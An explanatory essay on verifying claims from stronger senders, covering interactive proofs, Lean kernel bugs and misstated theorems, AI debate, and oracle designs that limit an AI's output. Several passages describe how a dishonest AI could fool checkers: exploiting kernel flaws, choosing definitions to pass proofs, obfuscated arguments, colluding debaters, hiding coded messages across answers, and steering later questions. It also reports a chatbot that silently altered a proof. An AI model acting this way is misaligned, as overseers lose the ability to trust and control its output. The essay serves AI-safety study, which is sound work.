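### A test that an all-powerful sender can't cheat

A reader can avoid much of this by accepting only claims that come with something to check. Anyone can confirm that 7 × 359 × 757 = 1,902,341, regardless of who supplied the factors or why. Finding the factors takes longer than multiplying them, so a weak reader can safely leave that work to a stronger sender.

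Some true claims seem to have no short evidence of this kind. In mathematics, a graph is a set of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the dots of one can make its lines match those of the other. A sender can prove that two graphs are isomorphic by supplying the renaming. Proving that no renaming works is harder, since two graphs of 50 dots have about 3 × 10^64 renamings to rule out.

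In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found that the reader can settle the matter by asking questions:

1. The reader secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The reader renames its dots at random and sends the sender the result.
3. The sender has to say which graph the reader started from.
4. They repeat this with a new coin toss and a new renaming, and the reader rejects the claim at the first wrong answer.

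Suppose two graphs each have four dots and three lines. In one, the lines form a chain, and in the other, they all meet at a single dot. Renaming the dots can't hide the one where three lines meet, so the sender will always answer correctly. With large graphs, answering may take enormous computing power, but the reader doesn't have to supply it.

If the graphs are isomorphic, the renamed copy could equally well have come from either, so the sender can only guess the result of the coin toss, however intelligent it is. The probability that it guesses correctly in all 20 rounds is 1/2^20, or one in 1,048,576.

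Soundness is a checking procedure's guarantee that the reader will accept a false claim with at most a stated small probability, whoever sends it. Here the reader doesn't have to judge the sender's motives or methods, but must keep the coin tosses secret and carry out a few simple steps correctly. The sender can still benefit from repeated attempts, as attackers of AI agents do. A sender that could start again a million times would have about a 61% chance of getting a false claim accepted. Using 40 rounds instead of 20 would cut that chance to about one in a million.

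Computer scientists call such an exchange an interactive proof. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on other people's work, proved that interactive proofs can settle every question a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computer would need an extremely long time. But the question has to be exact, and nobody has found an exact version of "Is this AI safe to release?"

### Proofs that nobody has read

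Mathematicians ask exact questions, and in 2026 they began to accept very long answers from AI. A proof assistant is software in which people, and now AI systems, write proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step against the rules of logic. In Lean, the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians, a component called the kernel does this checking. Other parts of Lean help write the proof, but only the kernel determines whether it is accepted. Like a verified parser, the kernel is supposed to accept or reject its input and do nothing else.

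*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes how quickly formal proof has changed. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took people about 20 work-years and had about 500,000 lines. On 4 September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which AI had written 13 million lines in 11 days. A person reading one line a second, day and night, would need five months to read it. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof, with a version in Lean, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force.

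The same method can apply to software. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging app. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. People have to trust about 26,000 lines, which describe the processor and state what the code is supposed to do, and the kernel checks the other 99.6%.

### A true theorem with the wrong name

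The kernel can check whether a proof establishes a statement, but not whether the statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance. It covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. People would soon notice this mistake, because nobody can prove a false statement if the kernel works properly.

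A statement that is too easy is more dangerous. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately misstated it by replacing the exact equality with a subtraction that stops at zero. Under that subtraction, 6 − 20 is zero, so the primes 3 and 3 pass as a solution for 20 and for every other even number from 6 upward. Six kernels correctly accepted a proof of this statement, which is true but isn't Goldbach's conjecture.

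Honest mistakes happen too. The AI agent behind *AI4SLT* (2026), a formal library of statistical learning theory, reviewed its own work several times without noticing that three of its target statements were wrong. A human found the errors by constructing counterexamples. Xena reports that of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

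Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. The company Axiom Math used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. According to Xena, understanding the theorem's statement requires about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most difficult ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof went through, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. This is reasonable evidence against an honest mistake, but it would be much weaker if the sender had chosen the definitions to make the proof work.

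People may also read one proof while the kernel checks another. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof of a true statement about a cubic polynomial and asked it to write the proof in Lean. The chatbot corrected the fault without saying so, and Lean accepted the result. They also found mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. In one lemma, the written argument needs four extra derivatives of a function and the Lean version needs five. The theorem is still correct, as they acknowledge, but the Lean check doesn't show that OpenAI's written argument is correct.

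### When the checker itself is wrong

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean accepted Kumar's proof, which he wrote with the help of AI, but the proof was wrong. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean's kernel failed to check one part of certain complicated definitions, and the proof exploited the omission.

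One such error is enough to let a checker accept any statement, because in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. Lean (2026) warned in its release notes that a malicious program could use the bug to get the kernel to accept any theorem. An independent checker, nanoda, had also accepted the disproof. It didn't have the same bug, but the week-old version Kumar used had an unrelated one, and the proof exploited both. The proof worked much like a malicious image file, except that people relied on the parser it attacked to be correct.

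Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug report. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, blamed the design of Lean's kernel, which handles complicated definitions directly. Other proof assistants build them outside the kernel from a few simple axioms, so a mistake in building them can't produce a contradiction. Paulson also knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a main kernel. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI specialised in cybersecurity had helped find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. A second checker therefore helps, though less against a sender that looks for flaws in both.

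By October, Lean came with four additional kernels. de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) describes one of them, con-leche, which has been proved consistent on the assumption that set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. The official kernel then checked the proof, so the case for trusting con-leche is still partly circular. A faulty compiler could also introduce errors into a correct kernel, so the developers made another version in a different programming language and proved that it follows the same method.

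Even when the kernel is perfect, its verdict can be misreported to the reader. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof with Lean's blue tick marks beside it because of a bug outside the kernel. People who looked at Kumar's proof could also see the cheat. But *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* bets that within a year some false proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI.

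The kernel's known failures don't make it a bad reader, because they were specific and its developers could fix them, whereas nobody can patch a gatekeeper. The kernel's main limitation is that most important questions have no formal proof.

### Letting two senders check each other

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to extend checking to such questions. Two AI systems argue opposite sides, and a person less capable than either decides which one won. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie.

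Suppose one AI announces the result of a calculation with a million steps, and another, the challenger, disputes it. The challenger asks for the value after step 500,000. If they disagree about that value, the error lies in the first half; otherwise, it lies in the second. Each question halves the range, so about 20 questions narrow the dispute to a single step, which the judge can check by hand without understanding the others. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) continues research into how little a judge has to examine.

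This works because the honest AI can find the error, which it can't do in an obfuscated argument. A dishonest AI might defend a false claim by dividing it into 1,000 smaller claims, each of which looks 99.9% certain, without knowing which of them is false. Its opponent may be sure that something is wrong, but whichever claim it challenges will almost certainly be true, so the judge sees one failed objection after another. If the claims are independent, though, the chance that all of them are true is only 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

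*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a debate in which one AI, the prover, divides the claim into parts. Its opponent, the estimator, gives a probability for each part and no longer has to find the false one. The argument must also be stable, meaning that small errors in those probabilities hardly affect the conclusion. The argument with 1,000 parts is far from stable, because raising each probability from 99.9% to 100% would raise the probability of the whole from 37% to 100%.

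The paper proves that an honest prover can always win with a stable argument made of solvable parts. An honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, even if the argument is obfuscated, and needs about as much computing power as its opponent. The tradeoff is that the judge will also reject true claims supported only by unstable arguments, just as Linux rejects safe programs that it can't verify.

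The guarantees hold if the debaters play their parts well and the judge decides the last small question correctly. The first condition could fail if the two AIs preferred to cooperate. The persuasion trials give some reason to worry about the second, since participants felt as well informed by false claims as by true ones. The title alone of *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), from a project with the Australian AI Safety Institute, shows that theorists still consider the problem open.

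### A short list of answers

When Lean accepts 13 million lines of proof, it outputs a single bit, a yes. An owner can limit an AI's messages in the same way even without a proof to check. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed two designs for an AI that only answers questions.

A counterfactual oracle chooses its answer as if nobody would ever read it. An ordinary oracle that tries to make accurate predictions may be able to make them come true. For example, if it predicts a run on a bank, customers who hear the prediction may start one. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes how the counterfactual design removes the incentive to do this. The system occasionally withholds an answer from its users, and the oracle always gives the answer that would best predict the future if that answer were withheld, so it gains nothing by influencing its readers.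 However, its predictions describe a world in which nobody acted on them, and the design works only if the oracle has the goal its builders intended.

The low-bandwidth oracle limits how much the AI can say, whatever its goals are. If the owner writes a list of 1,024 answers and the AI may only choose one, its message carries ten bits (2^10 = 1,024). At five minutes per answer, one person could examine the whole list in about 85 hours, before the AI sends anything. The AI can't tell the guard a story about his sick daughter unless that story is on the list.

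The owner has to examine what people would do after each possible answer, as well as the answer's wording. If chemists ask which of 1,024 compounds to make first, a hostile AI can pick the most dangerous one. It can't do anything worse than that, so the list should contain only compounds that are safe enough to make. As with the turnstile, a more intelligent sender has no further options.

Limiting an oracle to a short list of answers removes much of a capable AI's value along with the risk. The oracle can pick the most promising compound, but it can't suggest one the chemists haven't thought of, explain its choice, or point out that they have asked the wrong question. A new machine design might take millions of bits to describe. If the owner adds answers to make the oracle more useful, the list soon becomes too long for anyone to examine.

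Repeated use has the same effect. Two answers from the list can form 1,048,576 sequences, which would take one person almost ten years to examine without sleep. A hundred answers carry 1,000 bits, enough to spell out 200 letters in a simple code. Most people would never notice such a code, but another AI that reads the log might. The AI could also use its early answers to influence which questions people ask later. Each answer could be harmless by itself while the series led to a result the owner would have refused.

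Wiping the AI's memory between questions makes a long plan harder, though identical copies might still arrive at the same plan independently. A safer rule is to limit the total number of bits the AI can send over its whole period of use, counting everything people can observe. If the AI can choose to answer after one, two, three or four minutes, the delay adds two bits, which turns 1,024 possible messages into 4,096.
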